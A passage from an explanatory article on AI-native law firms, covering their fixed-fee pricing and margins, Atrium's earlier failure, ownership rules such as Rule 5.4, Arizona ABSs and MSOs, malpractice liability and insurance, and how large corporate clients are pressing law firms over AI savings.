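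The price may also fall. Mohler expects lawyers' time on certain MSAs to drop to 30 or 40 minutes and says the firm will then charge less for them. At 40 minutes, General Legal would have an 82% margin on a $500 contract, and a competitor that accepted a 40% margin could charge $152. In December 2025, Soxton, which mostly serves very young start-ups, was already asking $100 for a custom contract reviewed by a lawyer, according to Business Insider's *A 30-year-old lawyer quit Big Law* (2025). At $136 an hour, 44 minutes of a lawyer's time would use up the whole $100.

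Falling prices would make volume even more important. At $152 a contract, a lawyer earning $180,000 a year would have to handle almost 2,000 contracts a year to leave a 40% margin. Lawyers may therefore need to handle the several thousand contracts each that Mohler forecasts.

### A fixed price rewards finishing early

A firm that bills by the hour earns more when the work takes longer. In LawFuel's *Ex-A&O Chief Wim Dejonghe Backs AI Law Firm Falcon* (2026), Dejonghe, who led Allen & Overy for 16 years, says that "the traditional model still rewards firms for the time that work takes". The article also reports that Falcon calls him a founding adviser, although some trade outlets call him a co-founder. Daniels doesn't think that lawyers at large firms try to spend more time on a task, only that nothing encourages them to spend less. Clients can dispute a bill, and professional rules limit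 fees to what is reasonable, but a client rarely knows whether ten hours was too many.

A fixed price reverses this. If a General Legal lawyer finishes an MSA half an hour sooner, the firm saves $68, which raises its profit on the contract by a third. The firm saves the same amount whether the lawyer had better software or skipped the definitions, and both look like fast service to the client.

This pressure can become strong. At Crosby, everyone looks at the minutes of human review every week and tries to bring the number down. Three times a week, engineers, researchers and lawyers discuss what went wrong in any review that took more than about two hours. Daniels admits that the lawyers came to feel they were working for the AI agents, which kept pushing them to go faster. Crosby then changed its software so that lawyers request the next contract instead of receiving it automatically. This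 gives them some control over the pace, but the target is the same, even though some contracts deserve more than two hours.

Crosby charges once per deal because a fee for every round of changes would reward it for being stubborn. Daniels argues that a single fee gives Crosby and the client the same goal of signing after as few rounds as possible.

This is only partly true, because the quickest way to get a signature is to give in. For the software company whose customer demands unlimited liability, one more round of negotiation to win a cap might take the lawyer 45 minutes and cost the firm $102, half its profit on the contract. The client would gladly pay for that round, since the cap could save the company. Crosby's own test found that AI models accept too many of the other side's changes, so a lawyer has to resist pressure to concede from both the software and the fixed price.

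Repeat business gives the firm a reason to be careful. A client who pays $8,700 a year brings in about $3,500 of profit at a 40% margin, far more than the firm can save by rushing one contract. This only protects clients who notice bad work, though. A client will notice a missed deadline the same week, but a bad liability clause may cause no problems for years, and by then the client may not remember who reviewed it.

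Fixed prices also change clients' behaviour. Clients hesitate to call a lawyer who charges $900 an hour, but if they have already paid $500 for everything up to signature, they have no financial reason to hold back and may ask for a call about each clause.

### Scope, surcharges and hard contracts

A firm can limit its risk with a written scope that states what the fixed price covers and what it excludes. Omnilex promises to agree on the scope, deliverables and price in writing before work begins.

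The more narrowly the firm defines the scope of work, the more of the risk stays with the client. In a hypothetical example, the scope for a start-up raising money from investors might cover the main documents and two rounds of comments from one investor's lawyers, but exclude tax advice and corrections to the company's old share records. If a second investor then arrives with its own lawyers, the firm can charge more because the extra work falls outside the fixed price. Several such additions, each with its own fixed price, can leave the client with a higher total than it expected.

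General Legal limits its risk mainly by charging more for long contracts, drafting and unusual work such as asset purchases. It doesn't limit the number of rounds, so it carries the risk of a difficult counterparty. Page count is easy for both sides to check but is a poor measure of difficulty. A 10-page contract with a hostile customer can take longer than 50 pages of standard terms, yet both cost $500.

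A firm's simplest protection against setting a fixed price too low is to refuse work whose length it can't predict. A firm that handles only a few types of contract knows roughly how long each will take, and can send a lawsuit or a complicated employment problem elsewhere. Some of the savings that AI law firms advertise depend on other firms taking the work that AI firms turn down.

Even among the contracts it accepts, the firm with the lowest flat price may get more of the hard ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. A contract that takes a $500-an-hour lawyer one hour costs the client the same at an hourly firm as at General Legal, but one that takes eight hours costs $3,500 less at General Legal. Clients often know which kind they have because they have already met the other side, and those with very easy contracts may ask a chatbot instead.

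In the earlier example, the firm broke even when about one contract in four took 8 hours. If that share rose to one in three, the average contract would cost $564 and the firm would lose money on the batch. To get back to a 40% margin, it would have to charge $939 per contract. That increase could drive away clients with easy contracts and leave the firm with an even larger share of hard ones.

None of the firms has published data that would show whether this is happening. A firm can prevent it by handling all of a client's contracts, which brings in the easy ones too. It can also look at each job before pricing it. Y Combinator's *Moritz* describes that firm doing this, with a flat fee quoted up front for each piece of work. Clients then lose the convenience of a public price list, but those with simple contracts no longer subsidize those with difficult ones.

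### Per document, per deal or per month

AI law firms use "fixed price" for several arrangements. The table, based on the firms' price lists and Chambers' descriptions, shows what one payment buys and who pays when a job takes longer than expected.

| Firm | What one payment buys | Known price | Who pays if the work takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Legal | One contract, until signature | $500 for 4–50 pages | The firm |
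| Crosby | One deal, until signature | $400 | The firm |
| Superlegal | A year's supply of contract reviews | From $11,988 for 72 reviews | The firm, for the review |
| Falcon | Six contract reviews a month | €1,000 a month | The firm, for the six reviews |
| Norm Law | One deal | Unknown | The firm, within the scope |
| Three Points Law | A month of legal support | Unknown | The firm, within the retainer |
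| Covenant | One review, with further advice by the hour | Unknown | The firm for the review, the client for the advice |

Superlegal, which reviews contracts under a pilot programme in Utah, is cheap only for companies that buy many reviews. The Small Firm Brief gave its price as $117 per contract, but according to the company's price list, *Say Goodbye to Billable Hours*, that applies to a plan of 360 reviews a year, which costs $3,499 a month. The smallest plan on the list costs $999 a month, billed annually, and includes 72 reviews a year at $167 each. A company that used only 20 of them would pay about $600 per contract, more than General Legal charges. Superlegal also advertises a start-up plan but doesn't list its price.

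Contracts of 10 pages or more count as two reviews, so a 30-page MSA costs $233 on the largest plan and $333 on the smallest. Only the largest plan includes negotiation support. On the smaller plans, a client gets the first markup and then has to handle the other side's reply alone or use more reviews. General Legal's $500 covers both the longer contract and the negotiation, so the real price gap is much smaller than the gap between $117 and $500.

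Falcon's monthly fee works similarly. It is €1,000 for up to six of what Peacock calls "high-friction" contracts, and a client that sends only one still pays the full amount. Falcon wants €1 million in annual recurring revenue within its first year. If every client were on this plan, it would need about 83 of them, and they could send up to 6,000 contracts a year. At General Legal's pace, that would take 10 to 20 lawyers, each bringing in only €50,000 to €100,000 in revenue. Falcon must therefore expect its software to save more time than General Legal's, or expect many clients to use less than their full allowance.

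A monthly retainer, such as the one Three Points Law charges, also favors the firm in quiet months and the client in busy ones. It suits a company with a steady flow of small questions, and it removes the hesitation about calling a lawyer. But if the client's needs grow, the firm has to renegotiate the fee or ration its lawyers' time.

Chambers reports that Norm Law charges only per deal, which is more definite than the firm's earlier descriptions of pricing by outcome and value. Its deals are far larger than General Legal's contracts and presumably far fewer. A firm with thousands of $500 contracts can easily absorb losses on some of them, but if a firm has, say, 20 large deals a year, one that drags on for months could use up the profit from several others. Such a firm has to price more cautiously or write a tighter scope.

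Covenant sets its prices by how predictable the work is. Investors pay a fixed fee for the software's review of an investment document, and an hourly rate if they want Covenant's lawyers to do more. The firm sensibly takes on risk only where it knows the cost, but the client is left with an open-ended bill for the negotiation. A review that finds many problems can also lead to more hourly work, which gives Covenant a reason to exaggerate them. That incentive is limited because clients can take the analysis elsewhere.

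Some of these firms don't promise fixed prices for all their work. Michael Pierson says most of Pierson Ferdinand's clients are still content to pay by the hour because its rates are lower. Driven Lawyers, founded in Amsterdam by former partners of Vondst and Freshfields, agrees fixed prices in advance instead of billing exclusively by the hour, according to Mr. Online's *Voormalig Zuidasadvocaten starten ‘AI-native’ kantoor met eigen software* (2026). That wording leaves room for some hourly work. Lina Law, which is opening in Belgium and France, will offer fixed fees "as much as possible", its co-founder says in Hilborne's *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* (2026). Driven and Lina both serve business clients, whose work can be hard to predict.

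### Atrium, which tried this before

Atrium was the best-known earlier attempt to combine a law firm with a separate software company and charge fixed prices. Justin Kan, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, launched it in San Francisco in 2017 to serve start-ups. It raised $75.5 million, according to ABA Journal's *Company that promised to revolutionize legal services confirms layoffs*. Clearspire had tried the same two-company structure and closed after four years and about $7 million, according to Above the Law's *Atrium pivots away from the shadow of Clearspire* (2020).

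Atrium's prices resembled those of today's AI law firms. In September 2019, Bloomberg Businessweek's *Twitch Co-Founder’s New Startup Rents Lawyers to Other Startups* reported that a membership cost $500 a month and included one hour of general advice. For $1,500, clients got a second hour and routine work on hiring, contracts and board meetings. Larger projects had a flat fee, starting at $30,000 for a Series A, a start-up's first large round of venture funding. If the work cost more than the quoted price, Atrium paid the difference.

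In January 2020, Atrium laid off most of its lawyers and said it would focus on a network of outside advisers. In March, it gave up that plan too, dismissed the remaining staff and returned some of the money to investors. The law firm continued under two partners who had joined only that January, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Atrium Kills Re-Birth Plan, Hands Back $$$* (2020).

Atrium probably failed mainly because its software saved too little time. Kan said Atrium needed an average of five fewer hours than a conventional firm to complete a financing. At a hypothetical average rate of $600 an hour, a $30,000 financing would take 50 hours, so saving five would cut the time by 10%. General Legal claims a saving of 73–78% on an MSA. Atrium also matched the salaries of large law firms and needed nearly as many hours, but it charged less. Legal Cheek's *Legal software specialist Atrium lays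 off all 100 employees* (2020) cites a report that Atrium closed because it failed to become more efficient than a traditional firm.

Atrium also employed far too many people for its income. Only 30 of its roughly 170 staff in 2019 were lawyers. Failory's *How did a $75 million startup close doors in 36 months?* reports that Atrium ended with about 450 clients and 200 employees. If every client had paid for a membership, memberships would have brought in between $2.7 million and $8.1 million a year, or $13,500 to $40,500 per employee. Atrium also charged fees for financings, but these would have had to be several times the membership income to cover salaries in San Francisco.

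Atrium also had problems with quality and trust. One former client, commenting on the news of the closure, complained about typos in legal forms and a business model that kept changing. Artificial Lawyer concluded that Atrium had misunderstood what clients were buying. It argued that investors and tech startups choose a law firm for its reputation, service and relationships, and that Atrium's useful but modest software for building and storing documents could not replace those.

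People who knew the business also blamed the attempt to build a law firm and a software company at the same time. Hans Kim, a partner at Atrium, had called this "incredibly challenging" (Strom, 2020, *Atrium Law's Pivot Puts $75M Into Legal Disruption Perspective*). Liam Brown, who ran a company that did both, told Strom that the hard part was succeeding at both before the money ran out.

A year later, Kan said Atrium should have moved sooner to "a flat rate hourly model", according to Global Legal Post's *'Don't build a services company'*. He presumably meant one hourly rate for all its lawyers, which would have simplified bills but returned the risk of slow work to clients. He also regretted hiring so many people and advised other founders against building a services company.

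AI removes the first of these causes if the time savings are anywhere near what Mohler says. It also makes the software cheaper to build, because a new firm can pay to use a general model that already drafts contracts, whereas Atrium's engineers had to automate one kind of document at a time. General Legal's lower salaries help too, though any firm could have chosen to pay less in 2017.

AI doesn't make a financing predictable or bring in clients. General Legal has opened a venture financing practice, and Leon Johnson's planned practice at Omnilex will sell the same kind of work to the same kind of client as Atrium did. Even if software does most of the drafting, an investor who changes the terms a week before closing will take up a lawyer's time. Under a fixed price, the firm has to pay for that time unless it has excluded such work in writing. Omnilex hopes to attract clients by recruiting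 a partner whom start-ups already trust.

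## Who may own an AI law firm and who answers for its mistakes

Atrium split into a law firm and a software company to get round a rule that still shapes every American AI law firm. Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, forbids lawyers to share legal fees with nonlawyers or to practise in a for-profit firm in which a nonlawyer owns any interest. A venture capital fund therefore cannot buy shares in an ordinary American law firm.

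Traditional firms can operate under this rule because hourly fees cover their costs and they need little capital. An AI law firm has to pay engineers before it has many clients. In a Bloomberg Law column, Eric Dodson Greenberg, general counsel of Cox Media Group, adds that partners have a reason not to fund this work themselves, because technology spending reduces their pay this year while the benefits go to whoever is a partner later. Greenberg advises Eudia, one of the companies that raised outside money instead.

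Washington, D.C. made the first American exception in 1991, but it is of little use to a fund because people who aren't lawyers may own part of a firm there only if they work in it, for example as its finance or technology chief. L.E.K. Consulting reports that only a handful of firms have used the option.

### Arizona licenses firms with outside owners

Arizona dropped its version of Rule 5.4 in 2021 and began to license alternative business structures (ABSs), which are law firms that nonlawyers may own in part or in full. Each ABS must have a lawyer responsible for compliance.

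Eudia, a Californian AI company, used this route to open Eudia Counsel in September 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Meet the $100M AI startup that wants to kill the billable hour*, reports that Eudia had raised up to $105 million that February in a round led by the investment firm General Catalyst. Under the licence, Eudia is technically the "provider of a law firm". Clients pay for legal work, and whatever is left after costs can go to the company and its shareholders without being disguised as payment for something else.

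Legal work may still be a small part of Eudia's business. The company also sells software, and in July 2025 it bought Johnson Hana, a European legal services business with more than 300 lawyers. Tromans's *Market Disruptor Eudia's 2026 Strategy* puts Eudia's annual recurring revenue at over $20 million in December, but that figure covers the whole group.

Manifest Law, which handles business immigration, also has an Arizona licence. *AI-native US firm opening in London as part of global expansion* (Rose, 2026) reports that Manifest Law uses software from Manifest OS, which raised $60 million in 2026. The accounting firm KPMG and the legal document company LegalZoom have Arizona licences too.

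Other states don't have to honour the licence. Most still forbid their lawyers to work in a firm with outside owners, and in January 2026 California's Assembly Bill 931 began restricting fee sharing with ABSs from outside the state. New York is somewhat more open to cooperation. According to the law firm FisherBroyles, two recent opinions from the state bar's ethics committee allow certain arrangements with ABSs outside New York.

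This may be why Rafi Law Group, an Arizona personal injury firm, chose not to rely on the licence when it took outside money. It is moving its back office into a separate company in return for $125 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Law Firm Severs Back Office for $125 Million Investment* (2026). Rafi wants to expand nationally, and a separate service company can work with law firms in states where an ABS cannot operate.

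### Utah did not license an AI

Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a pilot that lets selected businesses do things its rules would otherwise forbid. Superlegal, the contract review company with the $117 advertised price, takes part. In a notice to customers, it says that the pilot allows technology-based legal services, "which may include the use of artificial intelligence". Some press reports went further and said that Utah had licensed an AI to practise law. Superlegal also has owners who aren't lawyers, shares fees with non-lawyers, or both.

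Superlegal holds the permission and can lose it, while its software has no licence or legal duties of its own. The notice also invites customers to send feedback to the court's innovation committee. An investor would probably give Superlegal's permission less weight than Eudia's licence, because it covers only Utah and a court can end a pilot more easily than a state can withdraw a settled licensing system.

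### A lawyers' firm beside an investors' company

Most American AI law firms work within Rule 5.4 by setting up two businesses. Lawyers own the law firm, and investors own a technology company that works with it.

Norm Law and Norm Ai are one such pair. Bain Capital, Blackstone and Vanguard invested in Norm Ai, according to an earlier Bloomberg Law report, although Greenberg describes them as backers of Norm Law. Blackstone invested $50 million in November 2025. Neither business has published the contract between them, so it isn't known how much of Norm Law's fees goes to Norm Ai, or what the money pays for.

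If the investors' company also runs the law firm's administration, it is a management services organisation (MSO). According to L.E.K. Consulting's *How Legal MSOs Are Restructuring Law Firm Operations*, an MSO typically signs a long-term contract to take over marketing, client intake, data systems, accounting, recruitment and premises. The lawyers keep control of all legal work.

General Legal uses an MSO, its chief executive, Ryan Walker, told LawNext. Walker isn't a lawyer, so under the model rule he could own and run the technology company but could not own any of the law firm. JP Mohler, a lawyer, is the firm's managing partner and also chief product officer. Artificial Lawyer reported that General Legal raised $11.5 million in a round led by Audacious Ventures. Under the same rule, the investors must have bought shares in the technology company.

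Omnilex advertised the same structure for its American practice. If Leon Johnson accepted it, the "American business" that Colliander says Johnson will lead is legally Johnson's own firm, and Omnilex supplies that firm and co-owns the MSO with him. Omnilex's *The business law firm* doesn't say who owns the American business, and no published document shows what Johnson agreed to.

Lawhive, a British company that serves individuals and small businesses, offers the same structure to existing firms. It tells American law firms that it will supply the infrastructure for growth while their lawyers keep ownership. The company raised $60 million for its American expansion, according to *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm* (Kahn, 2026).

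### The fee that links the two companies

The MSO cannot take a percentage of the law firm's revenue, because that would be fee sharing. National Law Review says investors therefore usually charge a fee per lawyer, a fee for usage, or both, and calls the result "synthetic exposure" to the law firm's economics.

With fixed prices, a usage fee is almost the same as a share of revenue. For example, a law firm might charge $500 per contract, spend $250 on its lawyer and other costs, and pay its MSO $150 each time it uses the software (every figure except the price is invented). The lawyer who owns the firm keeps $100, and the MSO receives 30% of revenue on every contract, as it would if the two had agreed to share fees.

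They differ only when the price or the hours change. If competition pushes the price down to $400, the MSO still collects $150 and the owner keeps nothing. If a contract takes as long as eight hours, the law firm takes the loss and still owes the MSO its fee. So the lawyer who "owns the firm outright" also bears the risk of the fixed price, at least until the firm can no longer pay its bills and the MSO has to help.

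Rich, Porte and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything Old Is New Again* that MSOs fit comfortably within the existing ethics rules. They work at Holland & Knight, which advises on these deals. Their argument is sound for the form of the arrangement, since law firms have always bought software and rented offices from outsiders. It is weaker for a firm that can't do its work without one supplier, on a long contract, at a price that leaves the lawyer who owns the firm little profit. A state regulator could decide that this lawyer owns the firm only on paper.

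The structure has spread to conventional firms too. Massumi + Consoli, a Los Angeles firm that works on company deals, sold a stake in its back office to Trive Capital, partly to pay for AI, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Law Firm Sells Back-Office Stake to Investors* (2026). Law360 Pulse's *PE Firms Leap Into MSO Frontier For Slice Of Legal Industry* reports about a dozen completed deals of this kind in the US, most of them small.

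### England, Switzerland and the European Union

England has allowed outside ownership since 2011 and reserves less work for lawyers. Only certain activities, such as conducting a court case or transferring land, require authorisation as a law firm, so anyone may draft a commercial contract for a fee. Manifest can open in London without becoming an alternative business structure (ABS) because the Immigration Advice Authority, a separate regulator, oversees immigration advisers.

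Garfield does need authorisation, since it helps users take debtors to court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, approved it in spring 2025. The SRA said that the system would not act without the client's approval and would not propose case law, where the risk of invented cases is high. Named solicitors are accountable for what it produces. Bloomberg Law's *First AI Law Firm Garfield Earns Court Win in UK* (2026) reports that Garfield won a freelancer £7,000 in unpaid fees in June 2026, the first known court win for an AI law firm. The win shows that a court will hear a case prepared this way, but one debt claim is not enough to judge how well the system works.

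In Switzerland, anybody can sell legal advice, but in most court cases only registered lawyers can represent someone else. Those lawyers must be independent. In 2017 the Federal Supreme Court interpreted this to mean that a company practising as a law firm may have only registered lawyers as shareholders.

Omnilex AG, the Zurich company, has venture investors, and *Marco Henri*, Omnilex's profile of its chief executive, names Founderful as the leader of its seed round. *Omnilex AG*, an extract from company records on Onlineinfo.ch, gives the company's purpose as operating and marketing legal software. Such a company can review contracts and pension claims in Switzerland, but it could not employ registered lawyers to represent clients in court. The "dispute" work that Omnilex advertises would therefore need a lawyer-owned firm once it reached court.

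In the European Union, each country decides who may own a law firm. Halmer, a German law firm, sold 51% of its shares to an Austrian company that was not a law firm, and the Munich bar withdrew Halmer's registration. Halmer argued that this violated the free movement of capital. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice sided with the bar (*Halmer Rechtsanwaltsgesellschaft*, case C-295/23), ruling that a member state may keep purely financial investors out of law firms because they might put returns ahead of the lawyers' independence and duties to clients.

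The judgment permits such bans but doesn't require them. A lawsuit is therefore a poor way for an AI law firm to open the German market, and Sweden's ownership ban is also safer from legal challenge. Lina Law, which is opening in Belgium and France, plans to seek an English ABS licence instead.

### How much money has gone in

The table lists the main rounds for which the amount is public.

| Company that received the money | Date | Amount | How it connects to legal work |
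|---|---|---|---|
| Eudia | February 2025 | Up to $105m | Arizona ABS |
| Norm Ai | November 2025 | $50m | Affiliated law firm |
| Omnilex | November 2025 | $4.5m | MSO planned in the US |
| Lawhive | February 2026 | $60m | MSO in the US |
| General Legal | By March 2026 | $11.5m | MSO |
| Manifest OS | 2026 | $60m | Arizona ABS |
| Falcon | October 2026 | €1.5m | Not public |

According to LawFuel, the Belgian investor Syndicate One led Falcon's round. The AI law firms have raised about $290 million in total, slightly less than the $300 million that Harvey raised in a single round to sell software to law firms. The total overstates investment in legal services, because investors in Eudia and Norm Ai were also paying for the software those companies sell.

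### What lawyers owe a client when AI drafts

None of these structures changes a lawyer's duties. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, the main American guidance, applies the existing model rules to generative AI. The opinion, issued in July 2024, is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

On competence, Opinion 512 requires lawyers to understand the tool's limits and check its output, but the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read every contract if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. This helps Covenant and Omnilex, whose lawyers concentrate on what the software flags. The firm should have test results to show, however, because it would struggle to defend reading only the flagged documents if it had never measured what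 its software misses.

Lawyers may not leave advice or negotiation to the software alone. The few-minute reviews Mohler plans could satisfy that rule for a simple contract, but a lawyer who routinely approves 30 pages in that time will struggle to prove that they used any professional judgment.

Partners and managers are responsible for supervision and must set policies and train people to use the tools properly. Under the rules, a senior associate at Norm Law may send out a document that the partner in charge has never read. The partner would be personally responsible for the associate's breach if the partner ordered it, knowingly approved it or failed to act while there was still time to limit the damage.

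Confidentiality is a more awkward problem for these firms because their software is supposed to improve with use. Suppose a client once accepted a high liability cap because it was short of cash. If software trained on that deal later suggests the same cap when the firm represents the other side, the firm is using the client's confidential information against it. Opinion 512 says lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns in this way, and that a standard line in the engagement letter isn't enough. Walker's "second brain", which stores each client's strategy, carries less risk if the firm keeps each client's information separate.

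Under the opinion, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI makes a task much faster. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge only for the time they spend, including time spent prompting the AI and checking its output.

This is better read as a limit on charging old prices after AI has reduced the work. Taken literally, it would remove the reward for investing in AI under a fixed price, since the firm could never keep the saving. General Legal's $500 fee is a fraction of what it says start-ups usually pay, so a client would have trouble calling it excessive just because the lawyer finished in 40 minutes. A large firm that still charges its old price of $20,000 for the same contract, after cutting the work by three quarters, would find its fee harder to justify.

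The Virginia State Bar has since taken a different view. Its Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 (2025) treats time as only one factor in a reasonable fee, and allows a lawyer to charge the same fixed fee with AI as without it if the value to the client justifies it. This seems the better rule, because clients who agree to a fixed price are buying a finished contract, and competition can lower that price without a regulator checking how long the work took.

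### Who pays for a missed clause

In the earlier example, a small software company's customer, a retailer, demanded unlimited liability. The AI could leave that clause in and the reviewing lawyer could miss it. If a data leak two years later cost the retailer $3 million, the software company would have to pay all of it, instead of the $200,000 it would have paid under its usual cap.

The company can sue the law firm for the $2.8 million difference. Whether a person or a machine wrote the draft, the company must show that the lawyer was careless and that the mistake caused the loss. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a client who blames a lawyer for a bad deal must prove that it would have done better without the lawyer's mistake. If the retailer would never have accepted a cap, and the software company would have signed anyway, the law firm owes nothing.

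If the claim succeeds, the firm's malpractice insurance pays first, up to its limit. The firm and the lawyer who made the mistake pay the rest from their own assets. The firm could try to recover the money from its AI supplier, but suppliers' terms usually cap their liability at roughly what the customer has paid them. At a profit of $200 per contract, General Legal would need 14,000 contracts to earn back $2.8 million.

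The investors normally lose no more than the value of their shares. Much of the profit goes to the MSO, but the lawyers' firm gave the advice and has the duty to compensate the client. To recover money from the MSO, a client would have to prove, for example, that the two companies are really one business or that the MSO's faulty software caused the loss. If Johnson owns the American practice alone, insurance matters to him at least as much as the value of his shares.

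Under Model Rule 1.8(h), American lawyers can limit their liability to a client in advance only if a separate lawyer advises the client on the agreement, and California doesn't allow it even then. English firms may cap their liability, but not below the minimum insurance the SRA requires, which is £3 million per claim for most companies and £2 million for traditional partnerships.

A law firm can narrow the scope of its work. If the written terms reasonably exclude tax, the firm doesn't answer for a tax problem it was never asked to look at. Software companies have far more freedom, since they can disclaim accuracy and cap damages at a year's subscription fees. An insurer's employee who uses Omnilex's software to settle a claim may therefore have much weaker protection than a client whose file an Omnilex lawyer has signed, even if the same program analysed both matters.

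### Insurance for thousands of similar contracts

Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so a client's law firm may have none. Some of these states make uninsured lawyers tell their clients, while Oregon and Idaho require lawyers in private practice to be insured. Some insurers have begun to ask about AI on their application forms, including whether the firm has a written policy and who checks the output.

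Insurance exclusions are a larger worry. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of claims arising from AI for several kinds of business policy, including professional liability. A traditional firm might accept such wording without much thought, but it would remove nearly all the cover for a firm whose software writes every first draft.

AI law firms also increase the existing risk that one mistake will affect many clients. Different associates drafting 200 contracts make different mistakes, but a single program may leave the same clause out of all 200. Insurance policies commonly treat related mistakes as a single claim. If 200 clients each lost $50,000, their losses would total $10 million, but a policy with a limit of $2 million per claim might pay only $2 million in all. If each lawyer handled several thousand contracts, as Mohler forecasts, this risk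 would grow much faster than the number of lawyers, which insurers have traditionally used to set premiums. Clients could ask about the limit per claim, the yearly limit and any AI exclusion before sending their first contract.

### Whether investors threaten lawyers' independence

Lawyers are supposed to put the client first even when it costs them money. Critics of outside ownership say investors have no such duty and will push lawyers to settle early, sell clients things they don't need or skip work that doesn't pay. The judges in *Halmer* accepted this danger as a good enough reason for a ban.

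At an AI law firm, the pressure could come through the software without anyone giving a lawyer an order. Whoever controls the system can set how many contracts a lawyer receives, which passages the lawyer sees first and how long a review can take before it counts as slow. L.E.K. notes that MSOs often employ a firm's non-legal staff and set their performance targets. A technology company that set targets for lawyers' review times would influence legal work even if lawyers owned the whole firm.

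Norm Law's affiliate, Norm Ai, also has investors from the industry the law firm serves. Blackstone's legal department is also helping to build the firm. A fund negotiating against Blackstone might reasonably hesitate to hire Norm Law, and would want to know whether anyone at Norm Ai can see its documents.

Defenders of non-lawyer ownership reply that lawyers who own their firms want money too. A partner with a profit target can overwork a case or neglect a small client, and hourly billing rewards delay. Lawyer ownership doesn't guarantee honesty either. In 2023, when the Solicitors Regulation Authority shut down Axiom Ince, an English firm owned by a solicitor, more than £60 million of clients' money was missing.

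The American evidence is mildly reassuring. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), by Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues at Stanford, examined the first few dozen businesses that Arizona and Utah had authorised and found no sign of substantial harm to consumers. Arizona has since licensed well over a hundred, while Utah tightened its entry rules and its numbers fell. In Bloomberg Law's *Nonlawyer-Owned Firms Fill Consumer Justice Gaps Left by Big Law* (2026), the head of an Arizona ABS defends the system against early warnings of rampant ethical problems, but that firm depends on its licence. Opponents and supporters have put competing bills before state legislatures.

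Complaints are the main way regulators learn of harm, but clients rarely notice a bad contract clause in time to complain. Low complaint numbers are therefore stronger evidence of little harm in debt recovery and personal injury than in contract review.

England's longer record with outside investors in law firms shows the financial risks more clearly than any influence on legal advice. Slater and Gordon, an Australian law firm listed on the stock exchange, paid about £637 million for a British claims business in 2015. The purchase failed, and the firm's lenders took control two years later. Clients' cases continued, but partners spending their own money instead of outside capital might have avoided the mistake.

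MSOs have a longer history in medicine, where they spread through dentistry and eye care. Investors have also bought hospitals, and Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) found in JAMA that hospital-acquired complications rose by about 25% after private equity firms bought American hospitals, compared with similar hospitals they didn't buy. Owning a hospital gives an investor more direct control than an MSO has over a law firm, so the result doesn't apply directly. But a similar effect at law firms would be harder to detect, because infections and falls could be counted before and after a hospital's sale, while no regulator collects comparable figures for contracts.

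## What clients demand and how the large firms respond

Colliander's article mentions banks that are pressing the large law firms they already use for lower fees because AI saves the lawyers time. None of those banks appears to have moved work to an AI law firm. Some other big companies have started doing more of their legal work themselves.

### What the banks, AT&T and Ford want

In early September 2026, the Financial Times reported that three banks were making different demands of their law firms. According to HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*, which summarises the report, Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings. Citigroup has begun to make firms bid for work and explain in their bids what they save through AI. Adam Meshel, its global head of legal, expects costs to "come down significantly per transaction",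 as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026). Morgan Stanley went furthest. Its general counsel, Eric Grossman, said the bank would put most of its outside legal work out to tender by the end of 2026, using fixed fees and other alternatives to hourly billing.

Goldman's question is the hardest to answer. A firm records the hours its lawyers work, but not the hours they would have needed without AI. "How should I know how much time I didn't spend doing something?" a senior partner asked 9fin, a financial news service. A firm could compare a deal with similar earlier ones, but it would choose which ones to use. In March, Engelland (2026) wrote in *Couples counseling at Legalweek 2026* that clients wanted proof of savings on specific matters and that most firms had no hard data to give them.

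Bidding avoids this problem. If three firms each quote a total price for the same loan agreement, Citigroup can choose the cheapest without knowing how any of them does the work. The bank must still describe the work precisely enough to compare the quotes, and it needs several firms willing to compete.

A restructuring partner told 9fin that such requests come up in "almost every pitch". But clients aren't satisfied with the results so far. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that 70% of in-house lawyers expect AI to make their outside firms more productive, while 6% think most of their firms deliver this.

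In January 2026 AT&T launched LegalEdge, an in-house unit that works much like an AI law firm with a single client. By May, LegalEdge had taken over nearly all of the company's legal research and e-discovery (the search through electronic records for evidence), according to eDiscovery Today's *LegalEdge Gives This Corporate Legal Team an Edge on AI* (2026). On some matters it was doing 20–25% of the work that AT&T had previously sent almost entirely to law firms and other suppliers. Its staff record billable hours, although nobody pays for them, so that AT&T can measure how well the AI works. EconoTimes' *AT&T LegalEdge Handles Nearly 100 Matters in Its First Six Months* (2026) reports that the unit worked on nearly 100 matters in that period. On 8 October AT&T announced a collaboration with OpenAI to help its lawyers find knowledge held across the company.

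AT&T also plans to cut its national list of law firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20, according to LawFuel. Companies have long dropped some firms so they can promise the others more work in return for a better price, so a shorter list doesn't necessarily mean less money for law firms. AT&T might have made this cut without AI, but its lawyers have linked the two. Susan McGahan, a senior legal counsel there, warned outside firms that they must get on "the AI train" or lose AT&T as a client.

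Ford's general counsel, Steven Croley, wrote an open appeal to law firms in Bloomberg Law's *Ford Motor GC to Law Firms* (2026). He is puzzled that most public companies still face the usual yearly rate increases, with little explanation of how the money pays for AI that will save time later. He says Ford's own use of AI far exceeds what he has seen from outside firms. He promises more work to firms whose AI brings "net savings" and less to those that fall behind.

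Meshel, Grossman, McGahan and Croley all speak for companies that pay legal bills. They benefit if law firms believe that AI saves a lot of time and that clients are ready to leave, and they lose nothing by warning firms publicly. LegalEdge is stronger evidence of what a client will do, because AT&T employs about 38 people there.

### Most legal work is still sold by the hour

About 90% of what American clients spend on law firms is still billed at standard hourly rates, according to LawSites (2026), which cites Thomson Reuters' *2026 State of the US Legal Market* (2026). The Thomson Reuters report describes firms and clients as "locked in hourly billing arrangements".

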